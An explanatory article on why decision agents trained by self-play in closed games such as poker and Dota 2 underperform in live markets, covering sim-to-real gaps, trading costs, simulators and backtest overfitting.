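# How decision agents trained in closed games fail in open markets

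## What a closed game fixes and a market leaves open

A decision agent is a program that chooses a sequence of actions to reach a goal. Such programs have surpassed the best human players at backgammon, chess, Go and poker, and some trading firms now use related training methods to buy and sell shares. A game is closed because its rules, possible positions and payoffs are written down and stay fixed while the agent trains. In an open market, the participants, rules and conditions can change, partly in response to the agent. An agent can therefore play its game superbly and still lose money in the market, and its record in the game may not predict the loss.

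### States, actions and rewards

In a game small enough to solve by hand, five stones lie on a table. Two players take turns removing one or two stones, and whoever takes the last stone wins a dollar from the other. The *state* is everything that affects what can happen next, here the number of stones left and whose turn it is. An *action* is a permitted choice, here taking one stone or two. The *transition* is the rule that turns a state and an action into the next state. For example, taking two stones from five leaves three. The *reward* is the number a player tries to maximize, here plus or minus one dollar at the end.

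A *policy* is the rule a player uses to choose an action based on what it observes. A winning policy in this game is to leave the opponent a multiple of three stones. The first player takes two stones and leaves three, the opponent takes one or two, and the first player takes the rest.

In bigger games the policy is usually a neural network, and it may randomise. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) defines a policy as a function from the history of observations to a probability distribution over actions. Reinforcement learning is the family of methods that find a policy by trial and error. The agent plays and collects rewards, and an algorithm makes the actions that led to high rewards more likely.

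The agent also needs an opponent. In self-play, it trains against copies or earlier versions of itself. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that one network can play both sides of a chessboard if the program swaps the two players' pieces in the description of the position before the network chooses Black's move. Opponents then require only computing time, and they improve as the agent does.

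Self-play can also cycle through strategies without settling. In rock-paper-scissors, a policy of always playing rock loses to paper, which loses to scissors, which loses to rock. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) proves that if such a chain of best replies settles, the result is an equilibrium, and gives examples in which it never settles. Developers often include older versions of the agent as opponents to reduce cycling. The Dota 2 agent played its latest version in 80% of training games and older versions in the other 20%.

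### What an equilibrium guarantees

A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies, one for each player, such that no player can gain by changing only their own. John von Neumann proved that in a two-player zero-sum game, where one side's winnings are the other's losses, an equilibrium policy also secures the highest average payoff a player can guarantee whatever the opponent does. *Successful Nash Equilibrium Agent for a 3-Player Imperfect-Information Game* (2018) describes this property as "unbeatability".

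Researchers measure the distance from that ideal as *exploitability*, the amount a policy loses on average to its most damaging opponent, compared with equilibrium play. For a pair of policies, *Student of Games* (2021) takes the mean of two numbers. Call $B_1$ the most that the first player could win on average by switching to the best reply to the second player's policy, and $B_2$ the most that the second could win by doing the same to the first. Then

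$$\text{exploitability}=\frac{B_1+B_2}{2}.$$

Suppose both players in rock-paper-scissors throw rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. An opponent who always throws paper wins half the rounds and loses a quarter, for an average gain of 0.25 per round, so the exploitability is 0.25. If both players throw each shape a third of the time, the exploitability is zero.

In rock-paper-scissors, a player who picks each move at random with equal probability breaks even on average against any opponent, even one who always throws rock. A trader needs to do better than that, because a trader who breaks even before trading costs loses money after them.

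The guarantee also depends on there being two players with opposed interests. If two friends want to meet but prefer different cafés, meeting at either café is an equilibrium, but they miss each other if each goes to a different one. The same problem can arise with more than two players, even when all the payoffs sum to zero. *Guarantees for Self-Play in Multiplayer Games via Polymatrix Decomposability* (2023) explains how self-play loses its guarantees in such games, but notes that self-play programs have still beaten professionals at multiplayer poker. The lack of a guarantee therefore doesn't mean an agent will fail, but good results against copies of itself are weak evidence of how it will do against strangers. The other traders in a share market are strangers, and some of them want to hedge a risk or raise cash rather than beat anyone.

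### One trade, with its costs

An *order book* lists the prices at which people currently offer to buy and sell a share. Suppose the highest buyer offers \$99.98, and sellers offer 200 shares at \$100.02, 300 at \$100.05 and 500 at \$100.10. The *spread* is the gap between the highest buying price and the lowest selling price, here 4 cents, or about 4 basis points (hundredths of one per cent) of the price.

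An agent that orders 1,000 shares at once takes all three batches and pays \$100,069, an average of \$100.069 a share. *Slippage* is the difference between the price a trader expected and the price it got. If the agent expected \$100.02, its slippage is 4.9 cents a share, or \$49 on the order. The order has also used up the cheapest shares in the book, so the next buyer faces a higher price, an effect called *market impact*.

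The agent has \$25,000 of its own and borrows the rest. Its *leverage*, the size of the position relative to its own money, is about four. The price then falls and the agent sells everything at \$98.00. The share price has dropped about 2%, but the agent has lost \$2,069, or 8.3% of its capital. If the account's highest value was \$26,000, its *drawdown*, the fall from that peak, is 11.8%.

The *Sharpe ratio* is the average return above the risk-free rate, divided by the volatility of returns, so it requires a series of returns and can't be calculated from one trade. If the risk-free rate is 4%, an account that makes 12% a year with 16% volatility has a Sharpe ratio of 0.5. Doubling every position with money borrowed at the risk-free rate roughly doubles both the excess return and the volatility. The ratio hardly changes, but the drawdowns get about twice as deep, so a buyer of such an agent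 should ask for both the Sharpe ratio and the drawdowns.

In the terms used for the stone game, a market's state includes the order book and the agent's holdings, the action is an order, and the reward is the change in the account's value. The transition is whatever the market does next, and no written rule specifies it.

### Chess, poker and a stock market

| | Chess | Two-player poker | Stock market |
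|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | Fixed | Fixed | Exchanges, regulators and brokers change them |
| Possible states | All follow from the rules | All follow from the deck and the betting rules | No complete list exists |
| Payoffs | Win, draw or loss | Chips, as the rules award them | Change in wealth after costs, which depend partly on the agent's own orders |
| Opponents | One, with opposed interests | One, with opposed interests | Many, with mixed aims; they arrive, leave and adapt |
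| Fresh practice data | As much as the computer can play | As much as the computer can deal | One history, which lengthens by a day each day |

Programs have mastered poker, even though its players, like traders in a market, cannot see what the others hold and are subject to luck. People often give these two features as reasons markets are harder than chess. Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues (2017) built DeepStack, a program that defeated professionals at two-player no-limit Texas hold'em in a study of 44,000 hands. The game has more than $10^{160}$ decision points, compared with roughly $10^{170}$ in Go. The opponent's cards are hidden, but DeepStack has the full list of hands the opponent might hold, and the rules determine what every finished hand pays. Its developers could also generate training data, and they trained one of its networks on 10 million randomly generated poker situations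 and another on a million.

Later programs have gone further with hidden information, still in games with fixed rules. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (2025) introduced Ataraxos, which plays Stratego, a board wargame in which players hide the identity of their pieces. Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent for an online strategy game in seven days on four graphics processors, and it beat the two strongest humans 189–67 and 32–18.

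Poker programs were also an early example of the risk in training on a simplified game. Before DeepStack, developers typically reduced poker's $10^{160}$ situations to about $10^{14}$ and solved the smaller game. Moravčík and colleagues report that four such programs could lose more than three big blinds (the larger of the two forced bets) per hand to an opponent that searched for their weaknesses, four times what a player loses by folding every hand.

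The supply of practice data may be the widest of the five gaps. The simulator that Straka and colleagues released produces over 40 million frames of play a second on one graphics processor, while fifty years of daily prices for a share contain about 12,600 observations. Records of individual orders are vastly larger, but Hudson River Trading's account of its own work, *Machine Learning at HRT*, describes market data as containing very little signal, which makes it easy to fit a model to noise. More detailed records also don't add examples of rare events, so a decade with two crashes provides only two crashes to learn from.

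An agent learns less from replaying the same history than from new experience. In small-scale tests early in training, Berner and colleagues found that using each piece of Dota 2 data two or three times could halve the speed of learning, and that using it eight times might prevent the agent from becoming competent. These results come from one algorithm in one game. Other methods tolerate reuse better, but a trader who trains an agent on past prices has to reuse them.

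### When the rules of the game changed

The five-a-side computer game Dota 2 falls between a closed game and an open market because its publisher, Valve, revises it from time to time. OpenAI's agent OpenAI Five beat the world champions 2–0 on 13 April 2019 after ten months of training. During that time, Valve released versions 7.19, 7.20 and 7.21, which added new items and abilities. Version 7.20 also changed the map. The new items required inputs and actions that the existing network did not have.

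Retraining from scratch every time would have taken too long, so the developers used a procedure they called surgery. They built a network of the new shape, set its parameters to match the old one's behavior as closely as possible, and resumed self-play in the new version of the game. Berner and colleagues count more than twenty surgeries, most of them done because the team itself had changed the agent or its inputs. The team switched to version 7.21d eight days before the championship match.

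Afterwards the team trained a new agent on only the final version of the game. This took two months and about a fifth of the computing power used for the older agent, which had been trained through the changes. The new agent won over 98% of its games against the older one. The comparison does not isolate the effect of Valve's patches, because the older agent had also gone through months of revisions to its settings and network design. The team also did not report how badly an agent would have played without being adapted. The episode does show that engineers did the adapting, using a working copy of the new game that they could run in bulk. When a market changes, the people training an agent get no such copy.

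### From poker to share trading

Sreedhar (2026) reports in *Sequoia, OpenAI, and Citadel Host Pokerbot Tournament at Harvard* that quantitative trading firms have long recruited through poker because they value the skill of estimating probabilities. In November 2026, the trading firm Citadel Securities co-hosted a contest for student-built poker programs, with a \$100,000 grand prize.

EquiLibre Technologies, a Prague company, has made the most direct attempt to apply game-playing methods to markets. Two of its three founders, Martin Schmid and Matej Moravčík, were lead authors on the DeepStack paper. The company raised money in July 2026 at a valuation above \$500 million. Stanislavova (2026) reports in *EquiLibre Technologies Raises Series A at €438M Valuation* that it has about 25 staff and trades US shares in partnership with Tower Research Capital. SiliconANGLE reports in *AI stock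 trading startup EquiLibre raises funding at a $500M+ valuation* (2026) that the founders particularly emphasize self-play, the method behind DeepStack.

This example of game methods at work in a live market deserves some weight, though how much is hard to say. The company claims never to have had a losing month, but Stanislavova notes that it has disclosed no performance data or methodology to support this. Reports of its trading volume also differ. SiliconANGLE puts it at billions of dollars a month, while Tech.eu's *Ex-DeepMind researchers land record Creandum funding to scale AI agents for Nasdaq* (2026) relays a company figure of billions a day. Volume doesn't measure profit, and without the size of the gains, the leverage and the drawdowns, a run of winning months is little evidence about the risk of a loss large enough to erase them. The agents also train on historical and live market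 data, so their results cannot show what self-play contributed.

Schmid warned in Bloomberg's *Ex-DeepMind Trio Bring Algos, AI Poker Prowess to Tower Research* (2024) that finance is too noisy for anyone to "naively apply" off-the-shelf algorithms from games or speech recognition.

Developers train language models partly by reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can score, such as a mathematics problem with a known answer or code that must pass a set of tests. These tasks are also closed games, because the task stays fixed, the same answer gets the same reward, and the model can try again. Researchers now let such models trade. *Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026), a survey of work up to September 2026, identifies 80 systems whose trading decisions have been tested in a backtest, a simulation, a benchmark or a live market. Only 47 of the 80 studies report explicit transaction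 costs, and 50 report keeping their training and test periods in chronological order. High scores on checkable tasks may well carry over to betting against other people, but most of this literature is not yet strict enough to show whether they do. The betting benchmark KellyBench tests this more directly.

### Five ways to fail

The 1,000-share order can go wrong in five ways, and each needs its own test. *Simulator error* is a mismatch between the training environment and the market. A simulator that fills the whole order at \$100.02 omits \$49 of cost. An agent that places one such order every trading day pays about \$12,000 a year, nearly half its capital, in costs that never appeared in training.

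*Regime change* is a lasting shift in how the market behaves. For example, an agent might buy after a dip because prices recovered from dips throughout its training data, but now they keep falling. *Reflexivity* is the effect of traders' beliefs and actions on the market they are trying to predict. If the agent's buying pushes the price up and other programs buy in response, the pattern it learned from prices recorded before it began trading no longer describes the market.

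*Exploitation* requires an adversary. For example, another trader might notice that the agent buys at ten every morning, buy a minute earlier, and sell to it at a higher price. Humans have beaten superhuman Go programs, which shows that great strength in self-play does not protect an agent from exploitation. Hudson River Trading describes rivals who adapt to its behaviour and train against its latest models.

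An *unknown unknown* is an event missing from the agent's list of possible states, so the agent has no probability for it. The economist Frank Knight called this condition uncertainty, as distinct from risk. For example, the exchange might cancel the agent's purchase of 1,000 shares hours later, when the agent has already sold them, and leave it owing shares it does not have.

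## Comparing the training environment with the market

Engineers can look for simulator error before an agent places a single order, by listing the ways in which its training environment differs from the market. Robotics researchers have done this for years, because a robot that walks well in a simulator often falls over in the laboratory. They call the loss of performance the *sim-to-real gap*. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents*, define it for a policy $\pi$ as

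$$G(\pi)=\psi_s(\pi)-\psi_r(\pi),$$

where $\psi_s$ is the policy's score in the simulator and $\psi_r$ its score on the same measure in the real world. An agent with a Sharpe ratio of 1.5 in its simulator and 0.5 in the market has a gap of 1.0. For a trading agent, both scores should cover the same dates. A simulator score for 2025 minus a live score for 2026 also contains whatever changed in the market in between.

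### Four places where the two worlds differ

Liu and colleagues group the causes of the gap by part of the decision problem: what the agent observes, what its actions do, how the state changes, and what reward the agent receives.

An *observation gap* means that the agent sees something different after it leaves the simulator. A simulator can give a robot its exact position, while a real camera gives it a noisy, late and partly blocked picture. A trading simulator may give the agent a clean closing price at the moment of the close, but a live agent receives the price later and may find it corrected the next day. Training data that contain information from after the decision have a different fault, called look-ahead leakage. Language models also have observation gaps. Liu and colleagues cite tests in which GPT-5 made errors in calling software tools on 13.5% of English instructions and 28.5%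 of Chinese ones. The models in these tests often chose the right tool but filled in a value in Chinese where the tool expected English. A trading agent with this weakness could understand a Chinese company's announcement and still send its broker an invalid order.

An *action gap* means that the same command has different effects in training and in real use. *Measure the Sim-to-Real Gap* (Zhou, Tavallaie and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that switches circuit breakers in a power grid. Real breakers take time to respond, and an agent that doesn't allow for the delay may switch several too quickly and cause a short circuit. Similarly, a trading agent whose orders always filled immediately in training might order 1,000 shares in the market and get only 600, get all 1,000 half a minute late, or have the order rejected.

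A *transition gap* is a difference between the training environment and the real one in what happens after the agent acts. For example, a simulated floor may grip a robot's feet better than the real one. In a market, what follows an action depends on other traders. If an agent in a replay of old prices buys every share on offer at \$100.02, new sellers may appear at that price a moment later because they did so on the original day, but live sellers who have just seen a large purchase may ask for more.

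A *reward gap* means that the simulator rewards the wrong thing. A warehouse robot rewarded in simulation only for speed may wear out its gears. Trading simulators often calculate profit at the *mid-price*, halfway between the best buying and selling prices, though hardly anyone can trade at that price on demand. An agent trained on that reward never learns to account for the cost of trading.

Zhou and colleagues measured the effect of the observation and action gaps alone. They took an agent trained on simulated Atari video games and made it play through a camera and a hardware keyboard, on equipment that cost less than \$400. The game's rules and scoring stayed the same. The agent had been scoring many times what a human scores, and its score fell by 1,160% of human-level performance. A new agent trained on the physical equipment from the start reached about 49% of human level after 10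 million steps. So an agent can fail badly in a game it has mastered when only its way of observing and acting changes, and a trading agent usually faces the other two gaps as well.

### How small errors add up

A simulator with only small errors at each step can still give a very inaccurate estimate of how a policy performs over many steps. The *simulation lemma* bounds this inaccuracy for a fixed policy. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) credits the lemma to Kearns and Singh, who proved it in 2002.

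The lemma uses a *discount factor* $g$, the weight that the agent gives to a reward one step later. With $g=0.99$, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of an immediate one. The reward at each step lies between 0 and $R$, so no policy can be worth more than $R/(1-g)$. The transition error $e$ is the largest difference between the probabilities that the simulator and the real world give to the same set of next states, a measure known as *total variation*. If the simulator gives a price rise a probability of 0.50 and the truth is 0.49, the error is 0.01. When rewards are the same in both worlds, the lemma states that

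$$|V_{\text{sim}}-V_{\text{real}}|\le\frac{g\,e\,R}{(1-g)^2},$$

where $V$ is the policy's expected total of discounted rewards. With $g=0.99$ and $R=1$, the highest possible value is 100. An error of 0.001 then allows the simulator to be wrong by 9.9, and an error of 0.01 allows it to be wrong by 99, which is nearly everything.

Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, show that this is too pessimistic for large errors, because the standard proof can count more misplaced probability than there is. Their exact worst case is

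$$\frac{R}{1-g}-\frac{R}{1-g(1-e)},$$

which gives 9.0 and 49.7 for the same two errors. They also construct an example that reaches the limit, and it translates easily into trading. Imagine an account that earns 1 every day. In the simulator it goes on doing so for ever. In reality, each day brings a 1% chance of a loss that closes the account, after which it earns nothing. The simulator values this policy at 100, and its true value is 50.3. If the daily chance of ruin is one in a thousand, the true value is 91. A developer could easily miss the second case, because about 37% of four-year records would not contain a single such loss.

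The number of steps the agent looks ahead matters as much as the size of the error. With $g=0.9$, an error of 0.01 can cause a loss of at most 8% of the highest possible value, compared with 50% when $g=0.99$. A developer can limit the loss by training the agent to look fewer steps ahead, but the agent may then ignore the later cost of getting out of a position.

The lemma describes the worst case, and a simulator's real error may be far smaller. However, training makes a bad case more likely, because the algorithm searches for the policy with the highest simulated value and so tends to find one whose value is too high in the simulator. Lobel and Parr show that the optimal policy in a wrong model can fall short of the best real policy by up to twice the error in value. Nobody can calculate the limit for an actual market, because $e$ is the largest error in any state, including states that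 have never occurred. The lemma also holds only if the simulator contains every state the world can reach.

### When costs are larger than the profit

Errors in the reward add up more slowly than errors in the transitions, in proportion to the number of steps, and *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* treats them as less serious. In trading they can be more serious, because the profit on each trade is so thin that a small error turns it into a loss.

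Suppose a strategy earns 3 basis points per round trip (a purchase and the later sale) at the mid-price. The share whose best quotes were \$99.98 and \$100.02 has a spread of 4 basis points. An agent that buys at the higher price and sells at the lower one pays the whole spread on each round trip, so it loses 1 basis point. With \$100,000 in each trade, the simulator shows a gain of \$30 and the live account loses \$10. At ten round trips a day for 252 days, a simulated profit of \$75,600 becomes a loss of \$25,200. More training doesn't help, because an agent rewarded at the mid-price learns to trade as often as it can.

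More careful simulators add a charge to each trade. Xue (2026), in *How Execution Assumptions Change Short-Horizon Sharpe Rankings*, uses the formula

$$p_{\text{exec}}=p_{\text{close}}\left(1\pm\left[\frac{\text{spread}}{2}+s_0+\kappa\frac{q}{V}+\lambda v\right]\right),$$

with a plus for purchases and a minus for sales. Here $s_0$ is a fixed slippage of 2 basis points, $q$ is the number of shares filled, $V$ is the volume traded in the period, and $v$ is the gap between the period's highest and lowest prices as a fraction of the closing price. Take a spread of 20 basis points, a purchase of 350 shares out of a million, a price range of 1%, and Xue's values of 0.15 for $\kappa$ and 0.1 for $\lambda$. The four charges are then 10, 2, 0.5 and 10 basis points, and the agent pays 22.5 above the closing price before commission. The charge for market impact is small because the order is small.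 It rises in proportion to the order, although studies of real trades usually find that impact grows more like the square root of size.

Xue ran twelve policies, five of them language models, on the same artificial price paths under six sets of assumptions about costs and delays. In a volatile market with two assets, the policies' ranking by Sharpe ratio under near-ideal fills differed greatly from their ranking under the default costs and a one-period delay. Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.21. One policy dropped from first to sixth, and another rose from ninth to second. In a calm market tau was 0.82, though the uncertainty ranges of the two values overlap.

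This instability comes partly from the short test. Each run had only 12 decisions, which is very few for estimating volatility. Rankings by total return agreed much better, at 0.70 in the volatile market. On a similar set of policies, agreement on the Sharpe ranking rose from 0.24 with two assets to 0.85 with ten. A buyer comparing agents should still ask for the ranking under several cost assumptions, because a fixed deduction from every agent's return would not show how costs change the ranking.

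Backtests on historical prices have the same problem. *Representation Signatures and Risk-Feedback Alignment in LLM Trading Agents* (2026) reports a five-year backtest on the S&P 500 index, Bitcoin and ether. The return was 96.5% with ideal fills and 13.6% with realistic execution and risk control, slightly less than the 14.3% from buying and holding. The realistic run also had 62 rejected orders, so trading costs account for only part of the drop in return.

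*OOM-RL* (Liu and Chen, 2026) reports how its authors' trading system, written largely by language models, performed after it began trading Chinese shares with real money in July 2024. In simulation, the system had been very profitable, with an annual turnover of 6,700% of its capital. Liu and Chen blame live fees and slippage, which averaged 0.08% per purchase or sale, for wiping out the simulated profits. At the simulated turnover, these costs come to between 5% and 11% of capital a year, depending on whether turnover counts sales as well as purchases. Over its first 73 trading days, the system earned 11% at an annual rate while the CSI 300 index of large Chinese companies gained 48%. After allowing for the system's exposure to the market, the shortfall was about 25% a year. Unless live turnover was far higher than in the simulation, costs explain only part of this shortfall, and something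 else must have gone wrong, such as signals that no longer predicted prices.

Liu and Chen then switched to weekly trading and made many other changes, so the better results that followed don't measure the same agent. Over the full 20 months the account gained 30%, compared with 40% for a passive mix of shares, bonds, gold and cash that they also held.

### Replays, artificial traders and generated order books

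Developers train trading agents in three main kinds of simulator, which differ in how the rest of the market behaves after the agent places an order.

A *price replay* feeds the agent recorded data in their original order. Balch, Mahfouz and colleagues (2019), in *How to Evaluate Trading Strategies*, tested how a replay responds to a large trade. They used an hour of exchange records containing 86,615 events, and inserted orders for twice the number of shares available at the best price, with 100 purchases and 100 sales in separate runs. The price jumped after each order, then drifted back towards its recorded path because the recorded traders kept sending the orders they had sent on the original day. An agent trained in this setting can learn to expect the price to recover quickly after any order it places.

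Developers can add rules to make up for this. The simulator in *Towards Generalizable Reinforcement Learning for Trade Execution* (2023) includes temporary market impact and delays, and rebuilds the order book from second-by-second records. But *Reinforcement Learning for Trade Execution with Market and Limit Orders* (2025) notes that many reinforcement-learning studies model only the direct impact of an order or leave impact out. Readers often can't tell which, since Xia and colleagues found that only 47 of the 80 trading-agent studies they examined state how orders are executed.

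A replay with no agent in it reproduces the original day exactly, which makes it look more realistic than it is. The better test is to replay orders that a firm actually sent and compare the simulated prices with the prices the firm got.

An *agent-based simulator* fills the market with artificial traders that can respond to an order. Balch and colleagues used ABIDES, an open-source simulator, with 100 simple traders that randomly choose whether to buy or sell and set their prices around a noisy estimate of the share's value. They ran each simulation twice with the same random numbers, once with a large order and once without it, so that any difference came from the order. With the order, the price settled at a new level. The order had used up shares in the order book, changed what the other traders held, and moved the quotes that some of them responded to.

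The ABIDES result agrees better with most models of market impact, but Balch and colleagues do not conclude that ABIDES is more realistic overall. Its weakness is that its traders are invented. Developers usually check whether the simulated prices share known features of real ones, such as clusters of volatile days and more extreme moves than a bell curve predicts. Many different populations of traders can produce these patterns, so a simulator can pass this check even if its traders would respond unrealistically to a new agent.

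Much of the research tests agents only in simulation. *Optimal Execution with Reinforcement Learning* (2024) both trains and tests its agent in the ABIDES simulator. Good results there show that the agent has learned to trade in ABIDES, but a buyer needs further evidence that it can trade in a real market.

A *learned order-book simulator* is a model trained on records of real orders to predict the next order from recent ones, much as a language model predicts the next word. The agent's own orders become part of the model's input, so the simulated market can respond to them, and developers don't have to design simulated traders. The responses may still be wrong, because large orders in the training data often coincided with news, and the model can mistake the effect of the news for the effect of the order. The model also bases each prediction on its earlier ones, so small errors add up, as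 in the simulation lemma, and a long simulation can become unrealistic. Developers test these models by comparing spreads, volumes and the timing of orders in real and generated data, or by training a second model to tell the two apart. The agent most needs to know how prices would respond to an unusual order, which neither test measures.

The three kinds of environment have different faults, so it is worth running the agent in more than one without retraining it. If it makes money in a replay but loses money in ABIDES, its profits in the replay may depend on other traders not reacting to its orders.

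### Remedies from robotics

Training in simulation has worked for some difficult physical tasks. Zhou and colleagues describe how DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center used a simulator to train a plasma controller for a nuclear fusion experiment, then ran the controller successfully on the real machine. They also describe OpenAI's work on a robotic hand, which took a 16-person team and 19 cameras. They do not separate the contributions of the individual remedies. Both teams could also check their simulator against a real machine.

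*Domain randomisation* changes the simulator's settings between practice runs so the agent can't rely on any single version. A roboticist might vary friction, lighting and the weight of objects, while the developer of a trading agent might draw the cost of a round trip at random from between 2 and 6 basis points. Suppose the agent can't see the cost in advance and its signals are worth either 3 or 10 basis points. The average cost is 4, so the agent learns to ignore the weaker signals. An agent trained with a fixed cost of 2 would trade on both kinds. If the real cost turns out to be 12, both agents lose money because neither trained with a cost that high.

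Developers can also vary the number of rivals an agent trains against. In *Market Making Strategies with Reinforcement Learning*, Fernández Vicente (2025) used the ABIDES simulator to train market makers (programs that offer to buy and sell at the same time) with zero, one, five or seven rivals. Another algorithm then shifts weight among the resulting policies as conditions change. The tests used the same simulator, so they can't show whether the method would work against real rivals.

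*System identification* means measuring the real system and adjusting the simulator to match. A roboticist might push a joint and record how far it moves. A trading firm can send small orders and measure slippage, the difference between the prices it expected and the ones it got, but it needs many orders. If slippage averages 4 basis points with a standard deviation of 20, the firm can estimate the average only to within about 2 basis points from 400 independent orders. That is too imprecise to show whether a strategy that earns 3 basis points before slippage makes money. Estimating the average to within half a basis point takes about 6,400 orders, and the firm still learns little about the cost of large orders from small ones. Liu and colleagues describe a related approach, *grounding*, in which a model learns to convert the simulator's transitions into ones that look like the real system's.

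*Robust training* looks for the policy that does best under the worst conditions within a chosen range. In *adversarial training*, a second program learns to pick the conditions that hurt the agent most. If a round trip costs between 2 and 6 basis points, a robust agent treats every one as costing 6, so it turns down a signal worth 5 even though trading on it would be profitable on average. The agent may never trade if the range is very wide, but a range that is too narrow leaves out the most harmful conditions.

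*Fine-tuning* continues the agent's training on real data. Some robots train entirely on real data. Zhou and colleagues report that Google and UC Berkeley used 580,000 real attempts by seven robots to train an agent to pick up objects, and that it then succeeded 96% of the time with objects used in training. Markets supply experience much more slowly, and each experimental trade costs money. An agent making one decision a second would need 427 trading days to take the 10 million steps of the Atari experiment, and one making a decision a day would need almost 40,000 years.

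Businesses outside finance have found cheaper ways to learn from real data. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes an agent that set prices on Alibaba's shopping site Tmall. The developers had no market simulator, so they first trained the agent on past decisions by human specialists and existing pricing rules. A Chinese hotel chain let its agent choose only the average discount, while conventional software decided how many rooms to offer through each sales channel. In a 2015 trial at five hotels, revenue per available room rose by 11.8% relative to similar hotels.

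These are useful precedents for giving an agent a narrow job and starting it from human decisions, but trials can overstate how well it works. Alibaba first tried its stock-ordering agent on a hand-picked tenth of its international products, where it cut the time goods spent in storage by 9.5 days. When the company extended the agent to all international products, it cut storage time by one day. The company measured the two effects differently, so the comparison is rough. Shoppers and hotel guests are also easier to deal with than other traders, because few of them make a living by predicting the agent's next move.

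### The same agents in simulation and with real money

The most direct evidence on the gap in trading comes from Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Make Money in Crypto?*. They tested 32 methods in a backtest on 2025 data from the cryptocurrency exchange OKX. From June to September 2026, they ran 14 of the methods in *paper trading*, in which the exchange fills orders with pretend money at current market prices. Four of these also traded real money for the last four weeks. They kept the methods' settings fixed and repeated the backtest on the new dates, so they could compare backtest, paper-trading and real-money results over the same four weeks.

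| Return, 24 August to 21 September 2026 | Backtest | Paper trading | Real money |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM (neural network) | −2.25% | −0.48% | −0.33% |
| TRA (neural network) | −9.21% | −10.82% | −14.74% |
| XGBoost (decision trees) | −3.60% | 0.34% | −0.79% |
| Qwen (language model) | 6.18% | 10.10% | 3.72% |

All four methods did worse than holding Bitcoin, which returned 11.63%, and only Qwen made money. The backtest was not consistently too optimistic, as two methods had higher returns with real money than in the backtest and two had lower returns. The average absolute difference between backtest and real-money returns was 3.2 percentage points, compared with 2.9 for paper trading. Paper trading gave much better estimates of the Sharpe ratio, with half the backtest's average error.

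The average difference between the price a method intended and the price it got was also about six times as large with real money as in paper trading. (The study's text gives the figures as 0.31% and 1.86%, but its table of live results labels them as per mille, which would make them about 3 and 19 basis points.) Delays were only slightly longer, at 47 seconds instead of 39. A developer who used paper trading to measure slippage would have greatly underestimated it.

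The longer paper-trading period helps to separate faults in the simulator from changes in the market. TCN, a neural network, made 63% in the 2025 backtest and lost 33% in paper trading in the summer of 2026. A backtest using that summer's prices lost 35%, so the sim-to-real gap was small. Either the market had changed since 2025 or TCN had been lucky that year, which is likely enough for one of the best of 32 methods.

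Averaged over all 14 methods, backtest and paper-trading returns for the summer differed by 6.25 percentage points. Qwen had the largest difference, returning 11% in the backtest and 38% in paper trading. A language model can give different answers to the same question, so chance may explain some of these differences.

Only one agent in the paper-trading stage, MacroHFT, was trained with reinforcement learning. It traded ether and made 38% in paper trading and 41% in the backtest for the same dates, after losing 10% in the backtest for 2025. It was not among the four agents that went on to trade real money. There still seems to be no public test that follows one unchanged reinforcement-learning agent from its simulator into real-money trading. The existing results also come from one exchange over four weeks, which is far too short to include many rare events.

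### Physics does not change because a robot has learned it

A pattern in prices may disappear because traders have learned it, whereas a floor stays just as slippery after a robot has learned to walk on it. Suppose that a share regularly rises by 10 basis points between 10:00 and 10:05. Agents that discover this buy at 10:00, pushing that price up by 4 basis points, and sell at 10:05, pushing that price down by 4. The remaining rise is only 2 basis points, which is less than the spread. Each agent's simulator was accurate when its developers built it, but became inaccurate because the agents traded on what they had learned in it. Theorists use the term *performative prediction* for predictions that change their own outcomes.

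The remedies from robotics do not account for how the market responds to the agent. Domain randomisation draws the simulator's settings at random, regardless of what the agent does, and system identification measures the market before the agent begins to trade at full size. Better measurements of a robot's joint make the simulator more accurate without changing the joint, but a more accurate simulator of last year's market may only help more agents find the same pattern.

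Robots are also easier to test than trading agents. When a robot falls, an engineer can put it back at the starting line, change one setting and try again. A trader can't rerun a trading day with one order removed. As Balch and colleagues point out, nobody can know how the real market would have moved without it.

The comparison with robotics therefore works best for an agent that trades small amounts of a heavily traded share. Its orders barely move the price, and its developers can measure the spread, fees and delays directly. As the agent trades larger amounts, its own trades become a larger part of the market that the simulator has to reproduce, and old data contain less of the information the simulator needs.

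## Checking whether the backtest means anything

A backtest calculates what a strategy would have earned on past data. Even with realistic costs, it can make a worthless agent look profitable, because the developer may have kept the luckiest of many attempts or the agent may have had information from the future. Developers rarely show anyone their bad backtests. Dimitris Melas, head of research at the index company MSCI, said "I've never seen a bad backtest," according to Quantopian's *9 Mistakes Quants Make That Cause Backtests to Lie*.

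### How a worthless strategy gets a good backtest

A strategy with no skill has a true Sharpe ratio of zero, but the ratio measured over $Y$ years will differ from zero by chance, with a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt{Y}$. Over one year the standard deviation is 1, so about one in six such strategies has a measured Sharpe ratio above 1. A developer who tries several and keeps the best can expect the following result from luck alone.

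| Independent strategies tried | Best Sharpe ratio, 1 year of data | 5 years | 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 1.1 | 0.6 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 1.4 | 0.7 |

*Week 10*, a set of teaching notes on backtesting, puts the Sharpe ratio of US shares since 1963 at about 0.40 and calculates that the best of 200 attempts on 20 years of pure noise can reach 0.73. That figure is an upper bound on the expected best result, which is nearer 0.6 but still higher than the ratio for US shares.

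Most of the inflation comes from the early attempts, so a developer who has tried only a few dozen versions has already introduced much of it. *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism* (2014) proves that fairly few attempts are enough to produce a high backtested return. On five years of data, about 45 independent attempts raise the expected best Sharpe ratio to 1. Bailey, Ger and colleagues (2014), in *Statistical Overfitting and Backtest Performance*, point out that a computer can easily test billions of variations, but even a billion independent ones would raise the expected best Sharpe ratio on one year of data only to about 6.

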